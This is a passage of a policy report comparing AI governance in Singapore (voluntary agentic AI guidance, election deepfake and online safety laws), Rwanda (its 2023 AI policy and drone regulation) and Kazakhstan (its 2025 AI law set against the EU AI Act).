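The last dimension is end-user responsibility. Customers should know they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with agents need training, including practice in the tasks the agents have taken over, so they can still do the work if the agents break down.

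### One company's help desk

IMDA illustrates the guidance with cases that companies supplied. Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, used an agent to replace its system for handling staff IT requests. Before the launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort every request into one of three tiers.

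| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the user; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

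Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rate for the agent, so it shows that the company cut costs but not that the controls worked.

The tiers also show how much depends on the company's own judgment. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and lets the agent settle them without an engineer. An engineer can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then the wrong employee may have copied the files. It is also hard to distinguish an access request in tier 1 from a change to permissions in tier 3. A regulator might have questioned both choices, but under voluntary guidance nobody outside the company has to review them.

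OCBC, a Singapore bank, set narrower limits on its AI agents. They draft memos on how private-banking clients acquired their wealth, but they act only when a predefined workflow starts them, and people check the figures and approve the result.

Like Taiwan's framework, the guidance doesn't change how developers train frontier models. But a Singapore company can restrict what an imported model can reach, which limits the damage if the model misbehaves or an attacker hijacks it. IMDA also advises companies to ask suppliers for disclosures and activity logs, and to look for alternatives or reduce the agent's role if the supplier's controls fall short. A large bank may get what it asks for, but a small company would usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Singapore deals with the models themselves through its AI safety institute, and uses trade controls for the chips that pass through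 its ports and companies.

### How general law applies

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but a company remains legally accountable for what its agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Suppose a clinic's appointment-management agent emails a patient's test results to a stranger. The Personal Data Protection Act applies to AI that uses or discloses personal data, as Mayer Brown notes, so the clinic cannot defend itself by saying the framework is voluntary.

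If the agent instead books an urgent scan for the wrong month and the patient's illness gets worse, the patient could sue for negligence. A court might then consult the framework to decide what a careful clinic would have done, which would give voluntary advice some legal weight. But the patient would still have to prove that the clinic was careless and that the delay made the illness worse. The best evidence would be the agent's logs, which the clinic or its supplier controls. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete, but the framework does not legally require a clinic to keep any.

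Singapore's common law also covers some harms that AI makes easier to inflict. Koh (2026) mentions in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* that victims of online harm can sue perpetrators for defamation and breach of confidence.

### Binding rules for elections and online abuse

Parliament has legislated where officials could identify a specific harm. It passed a ban on manipulated election content on 15 October 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), a law firm's client alert. From the writ that starts an election until polling closes, nobody may publish online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) states that the rule covers dubbing and ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

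Using a candidate's real words in a false context can also break the law. The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025) gives the example of an advertisement that makes a candidate appear to promise public housing on the site of a temple, when the candidate was talking about a vacant plot.

Candidates can ask the returning officer, who runs the election, to order the content's removal. People who publish or share it face a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, and platforms that disobey face fines of up to S$1 million, according to Baker McKenzie. A candidate who lies to get true content removed also commits an offence. The ban first applied to the general election of May 2025. It lapsed when polling closed and will apply again when the next election writ is issued.

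The second law deals with online abuse, whether or not the abuser used AI. Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, and its first provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, when a new Online Safety Commission opened. The act lists 13 kinds of harm, and the commission is starting with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxing (publishing someone's personal details to hurt them), harassment and stalking, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). The five do not include the act's category for inauthentic material, which addresses deepfakes directly. For now, a victim of a fake video has to show that it also amounts to one of the five harms, such as sexual harassment.

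The commission can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of an online group or the platform to take the material down. Disobeying is a crime, and the commission can then have internet providers block a site or app stores withdraw an app, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026). Victims can also sue for damages and ask the commission to identify an anonymous abuser so they know whom to sue.

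Twelve platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and WeChat, have six hours to respond to victims' notices in straightforward cases of intimate images or child abuse material, 24 hours in other cases of those kinds, and 48 hours for harassment, doxing and stalking. Chee (2026) reports in *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms* that the law minister called these times a starting point and wants to shorten them.

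The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months. Sardar (2026) writes in *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* that more than 90 percent of the reports referred to platforms had been resolved, a share that excludes any reports the commission did not refer. Some of the cases involved AI, since the commissioner discussed AI sextortion with Zachariah (2026) in *500+ reports in 2 months*, but the headline figures do not separate AI-made material from the rest.

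Financial firms face firmer expectations too. MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025, in a statement that Mondo Visione republished as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), and issued them on 7 October 2026. The parts on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on controls over each AI system in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines are still soft law, but MAS supervises the banks and can take into account a failure to follow them, so a bank has a much stronger reason to comply than a shop has to follow the agent framework.

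### The objection about redress

Critics of voluntary rules object that they give injured people nothing to enforce. For example, X0PA, one of the companies in the agent framework, sells recruitment agents and keeps human recruiters in charge of shortlisting and final selection. An employer who removed those checks would go against the framework's advice, but an applicant rejected by the agent could not sue over that and might never learn that an agent was involved. General law might help, for instance if the employer misused personal data, but the applicant would have to discover the misuse first.

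The government answers that the organisation that deploys the AI is already responsible for it. In a 2026 reply to a member of parliament, MDDI called human and organisational accountability central to its approach and wrote that controls should match a system's risks and autonomy. Asked whether tighter requirements might follow, it referred the member to an answer of 7 July 2026 about high-risk uses. The online safety act supports the government's case because, once the harm was clear, it gave victims a regulator and a right to sue.

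The reply is convincing about who should pay but weak on how an injured person would prove the case. A duty to disclose the use of AI and keep records would solve much of that problem without a general AI statute. Singapore so far recommends disclosure and record-keeping but does not require them.

Waiting to legislate until the harm is clear also hurts the first victims. Renae Cheng, a content creator, spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos that showed a stranger kissing and groping her, according to AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). The Online Safety Commission had been open for less than a week when the article appeared. Her harasser lives abroad, so an order to the platform may help her more than a right to sue him.

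### What the guidance can have caused

Much of the evidence that Singapore's approach works is lists of participants. The AI Verify Foundation had more than 60 general members when it started, and a similar number of companies commented on the agent framework. These figures show that companies find it worthwhile to take part, but they do not measure how many others use the toolkit or whether customers of the companies that use it suffer fewer errors.

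Another weakness of the case studies as evidence of influence is that the framework partly records what government agencies and leading companies were already doing, since IMDA collected their current best practices. Dayos might have sorted its IT requests the same way without the framework. The guidance is more likely to change what smaller companies do, because they can copy a worked example instead of hiring a consultant, but they are the least likely to appear in the case studies.

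Foreign AI companies have come to Singapore. OpenAI announced an office there in 2024, and Google DeepMind announced a research laboratory in 2025. The frameworks probably had little to do with this. Singapore produces about $108,000 per person and has English-speaking courts, low corporate tax and good connections to the rest of Asia. Google and Facebook ran regional headquarters there before the first framework appeared. The lack of a burdensome AI law may have helped, but a government can avoid passing such a law without writing any guidance.

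Tax policy will make later figures harder to interpret. For 2027 and 2028, companies will be able to deduct 400 percent of their qualifying AI spending, up to S$50,000 of spending a year, according to Mayer Brown. At the standard tax rate of 17 percent, a profitable company that spends the full S$50,000 could save S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The extra saving covers about half of the spending. If more small companies adopt AI in 2027, the tax break will be a more likely explanation than the agent framework.

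The effect on other governments' documents is easier to trace. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics that uses the same four headings as Singapore's 2020 framework, including internal governance and communication with customers. ASEAN's 2025 supplement on generative AI largely follows the nine themes of Singapore's 2024 framework. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, according to MDDI.

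This influence does not need a large market, unlike the part of the Brussels effect that works through companies. Singapore had a finished text, and officials to explain it, before most of its neighbours had begun to write one. For a small state, such influence may be the most distinctive benefit of moving early. The shared headings show that the text was convenient to adopt, but they are not independent evidence that it prevents harm, because the governments that borrowed it had no results to judge it by.

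Singapore has also worked with the United States to map AI Verify onto the American AI risk management framework, so a company that has completed one can see which parts of the other it already satisfies. The mapping reduces duplicate paperwork, though it did not require the United States to change its framework.

ASEAN's guide is also voluntary, and its members' rules have diverged even though they agreed on it. Vietnam, for example, passed a binding AI law in December 2025.

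## Rwanda's AI policy and its earlier drone rules

When Singapore began writing AI guidance, it already had experienced regulators and companies able to comment on drafts. Rwanda had few specialists in government or business, and its 2023 national AI policy is largely a plan to train them. Rwanda is the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published AI strategy, according to a World Bank study described in *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* (Kamanzi, 2026).

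The policy runs until 2028, so it is too early for a final judgment. But Rwanda earlier wrote rules for delivery drones, another technology it imported, and researchers have measured what the drones achieved.

### What the 2023 policy contains

*The National AI Policy*, the published summary by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, sets out 14 recommendations in six priority areas. It classes skills, computing and data as enablers, adoption by government and business as accelerators, and ethics guidelines as the only safeguard. A plan for the financial years 2023/24 to 2027/28 names a lead institution for each activity.

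| Priority area | Recommendations | Planned activities | Example of an activity | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | 4 | 21 | Tax relief and grants for employers who retrain staff | Professionals trained |
| Infrastructure and computing | 2 | 18 | A plan for a data centre serving the continent | Change in the cost of cloud services |
| Data | 1 | 7 | A taskforce on data sharing | Size of open datasets |
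| Public sector | 3 | 10 | Guidelines for buying AI | AI tools that government uses |
| Private sector | 2 | 12 | A fund to invest in AI start-ups | Venture capital invested |
| Ethics guidelines | 2 | 7 | Regulatory sandbox projects | Companies using the guidelines |

Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible, has said that 70 percent of the policy is about skills (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*). But the skills area has only 21 of the policy's 75 activities, or 28 percent, and adding the training in other areas still leaves the share below half. Ingabire may have been referring to the share of money or pages instead.

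The indicators mostly count actions by the government and companies. None of them counts wrong diagnoses, unfair refusals or complaints, so Rwanda could meet every indicator without knowing whether AI had harmed anyone. The summary also sets no numerical targets. One indicator is the number of Rwanda-trained specialists who take jobs elsewhere, described as a "skills export", although a hospital or ministry trying to hire them might consider their departure a loss.

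The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported in May 2023 that the policy needed $76.5 million over five years. At least $1.2 million of that, about 1.6 percent, was already funded or budgeted. The government was counting on an AI sector potentially worth $589 million within the same five years.

### Who helped to draft it

The ministry wrote the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), whose responsibilities include telecommunications. Three organisations supported them: FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali.

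The World Economic Forum launched the Kigali centre with the ministry in 2020. In *Rwanda's AI strategy*, the Forum credits the centre with combining international ideas and Rwanda's needs. The centre works under the ministry, so it is not simply a foreign adviser. But it has an interest in the plan it helped design, because the plan gives it work on data sharing, procurement and an annual index of AI readiness.

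The policy's economic goals come from existing national plans. The drafters consulted more than 120 people in eight workshops and also used surveys and interviews. Healthcare, farming and digital payments are obvious places for Rwanda to look for benefits. The policy's ethics are less local, since RURA's guidelines rest on the same five principles that Luciano Floridi and colleagues had proposed for Europe in *AI4People* (2018). These are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, doing good, avoiding harm, leaving people in control, being fair and being able to explain a decision).

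Borrowed principles can still be good, and the workshops gave Rwandans a chance to object to them. The drafters could use the workshops to learn what local organisations wanted, but no country could yet show that an AI policy of this kind had worked. The policy also commits Rwanda to helping shape international principles, and the government has since worked with Singapore on an AI playbook for small states.

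### Plan and delivery

Donors probably influenced how the policy was carried out more than how it was written, because they supplied much of the money. The largest reported sum is for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which supports practical uses of AI. The Gates Foundation first promised the hub $7.5 million over three years and later raised this to $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The larger sum is nearly 15 times the funding in place when the policy began.

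The hub's first five projects are a telemedicine service, forecasts of demand for medicines, ultrasound for pregnant women, advice for farmers and automatic marking of primary school tests. All five address real needs in Rwanda and match the foundation's interests in health, education and agriculture. None of them trains inspectors or investigates complaints. Donors can report the number of patients scanned or tests marked much more easily than the value of a competent regulator.

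Rwanda has carried out some of the less visible parts of the plan as well:

- **Data:** In May 2025 the cabinet approved a policy that lets public institutions exchange data under binding agreements.
- **Training:** About 150 members and staff of parliament attended a one-day AI course in November 2025, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*.
- **Procurement:** In February 2026 the finance ministry issued an order that lets agencies buy prototypes. An agency can describe a problem and pay several companies to develop solutions in stages, without choosing the technology in advance.

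In *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) found that few Rwandans had advanced AI skills and that universities and start-ups often relied on expensive foreign cloud services. It described regulators' knowledge of AI as "still emerging". UNDP also urged the government to put the AI policy's implementation plan into operation, three years after the cabinet approved the policy.

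Rwanda looks better in international rankings. DG Trésor, the French treasury, puts it 78th for AI readiness in 2024, six places higher than the year before. Rwanda came 51st for government but 118th for infrastructure and data, and 108th for technology. A country can rise in a ranking that counts official plans even if no clinic has a useful tool yet, so the ranking is a poor test of this policy. According to the OECD policy database's entry *The National AI Policy* (2025), nobody had yet evaluated the policy.

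### From an AI office to an AI agency

The policy called for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry during the first year. The office was to coordinate other institutions, promote responsible use and monitor the plan's results.

The ministry seems to have set up an office in time. In June 2024, the last month of the plan's first financial year, a senior technologist there told The New Times that the ministry had "established an AI office". Two years later, the news site iAfrica reported that the new national agency would take over that office's responsibilities. Neither report gives the office's staff, budget or results, so it is hard to say what it did.

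The Responsible AI Office was supposed to coordinate the institutions working on AI, but the minister's account suggests that it did not succeed. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved national AI agency*, Ingabire said that several institutions were doing important AI work, "yet none holding a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale". The office may have lacked money, or it may have lacked authority, since an office inside one ministry cannot easily direct other ministries.

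The cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. Its mandate covers government services, research, skills, ethics and safety, industry and international partnerships. The Kigali centre will keep working on policy and regulatory experiments, while the agency focuses on putting AI to use. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed heads of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to the allAfrica news report *Rwanda* (2026). The head of operations had run the AI Scaling Hub.

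Ingabire named five problems for the agency to solve: slow implementation, poor access to data, and shortages of computing power, talent and investment. Safety is part of the agency's mandate but not one of the five problems. An agency that has to increase the use of AI could also find it awkward to stop a popular project that turned out to be dangerous. A separate regulator would avoid that conflict, but it would compete with the agency for the same few specialists.

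### What binds companies now

Rwanda has no AI statute. The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found none in its July 2026 review. In November, Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, was still calling for one in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (allAfrica, 2026).

Rwanda's closest equivalent to an AI bill is a planned revision of its 2016 law on information and communication technologies. Officials want the revision to add rules on AI transparency and accountability, according to The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*. While it is only planned, the revision places no duties on companies. The existing law took eight years from proposal to approval, and the ministry has promised to move faster this time.

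Rwanda's 2021 data protection law is the main law that already applies to AI. Like many other countries' data protection laws, it resembles Europe's. It covers any organisation, in Rwanda or abroad, that handles the personal data of people in Rwanda. These organisations must register with the National Cyber Security Authority, process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and get the authority's permission to store personal data outside the country. Existing organisations had until October 2023 to comply.

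A clinic in Kigali that wants to use an American company's software to transcribe consultations must have a lawful basis for recording patients, and it needs permission before the recordings go to a server abroad. The permission requirement lets officials ask questions before the software comes into use. It could be hardest on local start-ups, because many of them have to use foreign cloud services.

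The law also gives people some protection against decisions made solely by automated processing. It does much less about harm that involves no misuse of personal data, such as a farming tool recommending the wrong pesticide. Mugisha gives the example of imported cars with self-driving features that Rwanda has not certified. He argues that if a driver activated one of these features and hit a pedestrian, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was responsible.

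iAfrica reports that the AI policy lets RURA act against systems that breach the ethics guidelines. The policy's summary gives RURA much softer jobs, such as publicising the guidelines, consulting their users and updating them every three years. Mugisha also describes the five principles as commitments without statutory force. The guidelines therefore appear to be soft law.

The Government of Rwanda has also announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American frontier developer that makes the Claude models. It extends an education partnership from 2025 and gives government software teams access to Anthropic's tools, training and technical support. It also covers work on cervical cancer, malaria and deaths among mothers and newborns. The announcement refers to responsible use but mentions no right to test new models before release or to receive reports of dangerous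 capabilities. Rwanda may gain useful skills from the agreement, but its agencies could also become dependent on one supplier.

### Zipline and the first drone rules

The cabinet meeting that approved the AI agency also approved a lease of state land to Zipline, an American drone company, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report on the meeting. Zipline had by then been delivering medical supplies in Rwanda for almost ten years. The government hired the company in 2016 to carry emergency blood, according to Tanis's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). Kagame launched the service in Muhanga, west of Kigali, on 14 October that year, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an opinion article on the drones.

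Blood spoils, hospitals cannot predict exactly which types they will need, and roads in Rwanda's hills are slow. With drones, a hospital can order blood when a patient needs it. Zipline's staff pack the blood and launch a small fixed-wing aircraft, which drops the package at the hospital by parachute and returns to base. The aircraft is out of the pilot's sight for part of the journey.

The United States introduced general rules for small commercial drones in 2016, but they normally required operators to keep the aircraft in sight. Rwanda issued its first drone regulations that year, a few months before Zipline's launch, and its civil aviation authority allowed the company to fly far beyond the operator's sight. This let Zipline build a business in Rwanda that would have been difficult to build in the United States.

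In January 2018, after more than a year of drone deliveries, Rwanda and the World Economic Forum announced a broader, performance-based approach to regulating all drones. The Forum also had a part in Rwanda's AI policy.

### How a performance-based rule works

A conventional rule prescribes the method. It might require a pilot to keep the drone in view, or a manufacturer to fit a particular engine. A performance-based rule sets the level of safety a flight must achieve and leaves the operator to show how it will achieve it.

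The following example uses invented numbers. A regulator permits no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. An operator's drone fails once every 1,000 hours, and one failure in 200 would kill somebody. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is:

1/1,000 × 1/200 = 1/200,000

That is five deaths per million hours, so the regulator refuses permission. The operator could fit an emergency parachute that prevents 90 percent of the deaths, which would reduce the figure to 0.5. Choosing a route over land with a tenth as many people would have the same effect. Either change would satisfy the rule, as would a more reliable aircraft.

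This approach suits a new technology because the regulator doesn't have to guess which design will be best. It also makes the rule easier to correct, since officials can change the permitted risk or demand better evidence without rewriting detailed technical requirements. But the regulator still needs people who can check the operator's calculation, because if the drone actually failed once every 100 hours, the parachute would no longer be enough.

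Rwanda could build that knowledge gradually, because Zipline's repeated flights gave officials a record of how the aircraft behaved before they extended the approach to other operators. The government's contract and its willingness to approve the early flights probably brought Zipline to Rwanda. The 2018 rules cannot have done so, because the company was already there.

### What the blood deliveries achieved

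The best evidence on the deliveries comes from *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (Nisingizwe et al., 2022), published in The Lancet Global Health. It covers 12,733 orders, about 12 a day, that drones delivered to 20 health facilities between 17 March 2017 and 31 December 2019. Hospitals had marked 43 percent of the orders as emergencies.

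The researchers compared the drones' delivery times with two estimates for road transport. They also used a time series to check whether hospitals threw away less expired blood after drone deliveries began.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average drone delivery | 49.6 minutes |
| Time saved against estimated driving times | 79 minutes |
| Time saved against the government's road estimates | 98 minutes |
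| Change in expired blood | 7.1 fewer units a month, a 67% reduction after 12 months |

Road delivery would have taken about 129 minutes by one estimate and 148 by the other. The fall in waste makes sense because a hospital that can get blood within an hour needs to store less of it. The size of that fall is less certain than the time saved, since the study's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 11.8 fewer expired units a month.

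The road times in this comparison are estimates and may differ from actual driving times on a given day. Other changes in how hospitals managed blood could also have contributed to the fall in waste. The study did not measure whether more patients survived, or whether the government could have saved more lives by spending the money on something else. Faster delivery also cannot help much if a clinic lacks staff to give transfusions. Tanis reports that the United States is giving the drone programme a major grant while cutting other aid to Rwanda.

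Even with these limits, this is much stronger evidence than Rwanda has for its AI policy. The drones did what the government bought them to do, and did it quickly in places that road deliveries served poorly. The results also support the idea that a small country can attract a foreign company by allowing something that larger countries restrict. But Rwanda's government was also a paying customer, so it is hard to say how well permission alone would have worked.

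### Which of these conditions AI shares

Some uses of AI share most of the conditions that made the drone rules easier to write and apply. The hub's ultrasound project, for example, lets nurses and midwives with little training estimate the stage of a pregnancy and identify women at high risk. Its software analyses simple sweeps of the scanner and gives a result in under ten minutes.

| Condition | Blood drones | AI ultrasound | General-purpose AI model |
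|---|---|---|---|
| Known operator | One company at the start | Health facilities | Anyone with access |
| Public buyer | Yes | Yes, with donor money | Only for some uses |
| Main risk | Crashes and failed deliveries | Wrong estimates and missed complications | Depends on the use |
| Visible failures | Usually | Only if clinics follow up | Often not |

For ultrasound, the health ministry could write a performance-based rule much like the one for drones. It could limit the tool's error in estimating the stage of pregnancy and the share of dangerous pregnancies it misses. Suppliers could choose any model that met both limits in tests on Rwandan patients. Because a missed complication is harder to notice than a drone crash, the ministry would then have to compare the tool's results with what happened to the women.

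A general-purpose model does not fit this approach as easily. The same model might help a teacher plan a lesson, advise a patient about chest pain and write code for a tax office. An error rate that is acceptable for the lesson plan could be fatal for the patient. Rwanda could set a separate limit for each use, but it would need staff who understood all those fields. For frontier risks such as loss of human control, specialists have not agreed on a measure that would let an official calculate an acceptable level, as an official can in the drone example.

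The developer can also change the model after approval. An update can change how an online model behaves without users noticing it as they would a new engine on a drone. Procurement contracts could require suppliers to give notice of updates, keep records and repeat the safety tests. The February 2026 order could make this easier, because agencies can test a prototype before they buy it for the whole country. The World Bank also recommends that governments buy systems that officials can audit and move to another supplier.

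Rwanda has already seen why a second supplier matters. In May 2023, a New Times article on the policy's budget cited Babyl, a telemedicine service owned by the British company Babylon, as an example of what AI could do. Babyl had more than 2.6 million registered patients and completed up to 4,000 consultations a day, and its nurses used an AI tool to decide what care a patient needed. Babylon collapsed later that year, and Babyl closed. Having a known operator and a public health system that wanted the service could not protect patients from the failure of a parent company abroad. Zipline is also a foreign supplier, so a successful service can leave the government similarly dependent.

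Rwanda's government has far more control over Zipline's drones than over a frontier AI model. Its aviation authority can inspect the company's base in Muhanga and ground the drones the same day. If a model from California became dangerous, Rwanda could do little more than stop its own agencies from using it.

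## Kazakhstan's AI law and the copying of European rules

Kazakhstan has a binding AI law, whereas Rwanda has only a policy. Kazakhstan's parliament adopted the 31-article law on 29 October 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. The president signed it on 17 November, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. Much of it resembles the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was still revising. Two days after the Kazakh law was signed, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU act's main duties by more than a year.

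### Risk levels based on breakdowns

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk. Matching duties to risk is a European idea, but Kazakhstan classifies systems by what would happen if they broke down or stopped. The EU instead lists the uses it considers high-risk, such as sorting CVs, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Under Kazakhstan's law, a system is minimal-risk if users would barely notice a failure, and medium-risk if they could suffer moral harm or material damage. It is high-risk if a failure could cause an emergency or seriously harm users, the economy, infrastructure, defence or people's lives.

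The difference matters for a system that works reliably but treats people unfairly. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group. In the EU the tool is high-risk because of what the bank uses it for. In Kazakhstan the bank classifies the tool itself, and since a short outage would only delay some loans, it could reasonably choose medium risk. The tool would still be unlawful, because another article forbids discrimination by AI systems, but the bank would avoid one of the law's two fines, which applies only to high-risk systems.

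Kazakhstan's law also classifies AI systems by autonomy, which the EU act does not. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. In a medium-autonomy system, a person can correct or cancel the system's decisions, and in a high-autonomy system nobody can. The high-autonomy category is the closest the law comes to addressing the risk of losing control of AI, but legislators neither banned these systems nor set conditions for them, and left the details to other laws.

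Kazakhstan's law fits general-purpose models poorly. Its unofficial English translation defines an AI model as software "developed to perform specialized tasks", which describes a program for detecting strokes much better than it does the model behind a chatbot. The EU act, by contrast, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

The law also assigns duties to owners, holders and users of AI systems but does not define a developer. The lawyers Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) argue in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that this makes it hard to divide responsibility among a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local company that adapts its model and the business that uses the result. They expect courts to hold developers liable under general rules. The gap is serious for a country that mainly deploys AI built elsewhere, because the company that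 knows most about the model is usually abroad.

### Seven bans and the exceptions for the state

Kazakhstan's list of prohibited uses is the clearest sign of European influence. Khamidullina and Greshnikov call it broadly consistent with European rules. The table compares the list with the European Commission's summary of the EU act. Some entries for Kazakhstan come from a companion law signed the same day, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025).

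| Practice | Kazakhstan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned | Banned |
| Exploiting age, disability or similar vulnerability | Banned | Banned |
| Social scoring | Banned unless another law allows it | Banned |
| Detecting emotions | Banned without consent, unless another law allows it | Banned in workplaces and schools |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Banned if the purpose is discrimination | Banned for certain protected characteristics |
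| Collecting data indiscriminately from public sources | Banned for databases of personal data | Banned for facial recognition databases |
| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | No specific ban | Banned |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Allowed for broad purposes | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Making sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | Banned since December 2026 |

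Kazakhstan's other two bans cover AI systems that break data protection law and systems that create content prohibited by other laws.

Most of Kazakhstan's departures from the EU act give the state more freedom. The companion law allows cameras in public places to identify people for the protection of the constitutional order, public order, health or morals, which could justify almost any police surveillance. Another law can permit social scoring. The rule on emotion recognition is wider than the EU's because it applies everywhere, but it is weaker at work because it allows the practice with consent, which an employee may not feel free to refuse. Kazakhstan's law is stricter than the EU act on indiscriminate data collection.

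### Labels, objections and explanations

Under Kazakhstan's law, a company that distributes AI-made images, audio, video or text imitating a person or showing invented events must add a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can easily notice. A company must also tell users when it has used AI to produce goods or services. Read literally, this second duty could cover even an accountant who uses a chatbot to tidy up a report. The EU's transparency rules are narrower and apply to specified cases such as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*).

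Users can ask the owner of an AI system to explain results that affect their rights. However, the law and the owner's own user agreement determine how the owner gives the explanation, so a company can influence how much it has to say. The law defines a user as someone who uses the system for a task, so a job applicant whose CV goes through an employer's software may not count as one. However, another article refers to users about whom a system makes decisions.

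The companion law protects such people better. It bans fully automated processing of personal data that creates, changes or ends someone's rights, unless the person has consented or another law allows it. This closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An online lender in Almaty that rejects loan applications automatically must explain the process to applicants before deciding and answer any objection within three working days. Unlike the GDPR, Kazakhstan's law does not entitle applicants to have a person review the decision.

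An applicant who wants compensation has to use the Civil Code, which has no special rules for AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it practically impossible under current law to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for harm caused by complex machine learning. An injured person therefore faces much the same problem of proof under Kazakhstan's binding law as under Singapore's voluntary guidance.

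Kazakhstan allows developers to train models on copyrighted works unless the owner has prohibited it in machine-readable form, settling a question that Taiwan left open. EU copyright law contains a similar opt-out for commercial data mining. Wolters Kluwer notes that Kazakhstan has no working mechanism for complying with these prohibitions, so a newspaper that wants to opt out cannot be sure how.

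### Small fines and little sign of enforcement

Owners must manage their systems' risks, review them at least once a year, keep documentation, protect the systems from intruders and help users with problems. An owner who discovers that a system may have a prohibited function must act at once and may have to shut the system down. Ministries can publish lists of trusted high-risk systems, and a company that wants its system on a list must pay for an audit. For most systems, however, the law requires nothing like the assessment that a high-risk product must pass before it can be sold in the EU.

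The fines are tiny. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, gives them in dollars:

| Offender | First offence | Repeat within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $127.50 | $255 |
| Small business or non-profit | $170 | $425 |
| Medium-sized business | $255 | $595 |
| Large business | $850 | $1,700 |

The fines cover two offences, which Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* places in a new Article 641-1 of the administrative offences code. The owner of an AI system can be fined for failing to tell users about synthetic content that could mislead them, or for managing a high-risk system so badly that it causes harm. A company that keeps no documentation or refuses to explain a decision does not break this article unless it also commits one of those offences.

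Under the EU act, fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or $70 million for a company with a turnover of $1 billion. That is about 41,000 times Kazakhstan's highest fine. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think bad publicity could hurt a bank or telecommunications company more than the fine would. That may be true, but only if somebody investigates and publishes the result.

There is little sign that anyone has enforced the law yet. The two lawyers' review, current to 23 June 2026, discusses likely enforcement but mentions no fine or court case. That is not surprising after five months, and officials may have settled complaints informally. Still, companies and courts do not yet have any decisions under the law to learn from.

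The government has put more visible effort into training and rules for particular sectors. The day after the law took effect, it opened a course for about 100 public-sector executives, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment*. It also began working with UNESCO to assess whether the country was ready for AI, including whether its legal framework was adequate. The assessment would have been more useful if it had been completed before parliament voted on the law.

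On 25 November 2026 a bill on AI in healthcare passed its first reading. The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* reports that it would set safety requirements and keep doctors responsible for diagnosis and treatment. More than 700 healthcare facilities already use AI, and one Kazakh system has analysed brain scans from over 23,500 patients with suspected strokes, so the bill regulates a use that officials can observe. It also suggests that the general law, less than a year old, did not give hospitals enough detail.

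### What 74 national strategies have in common

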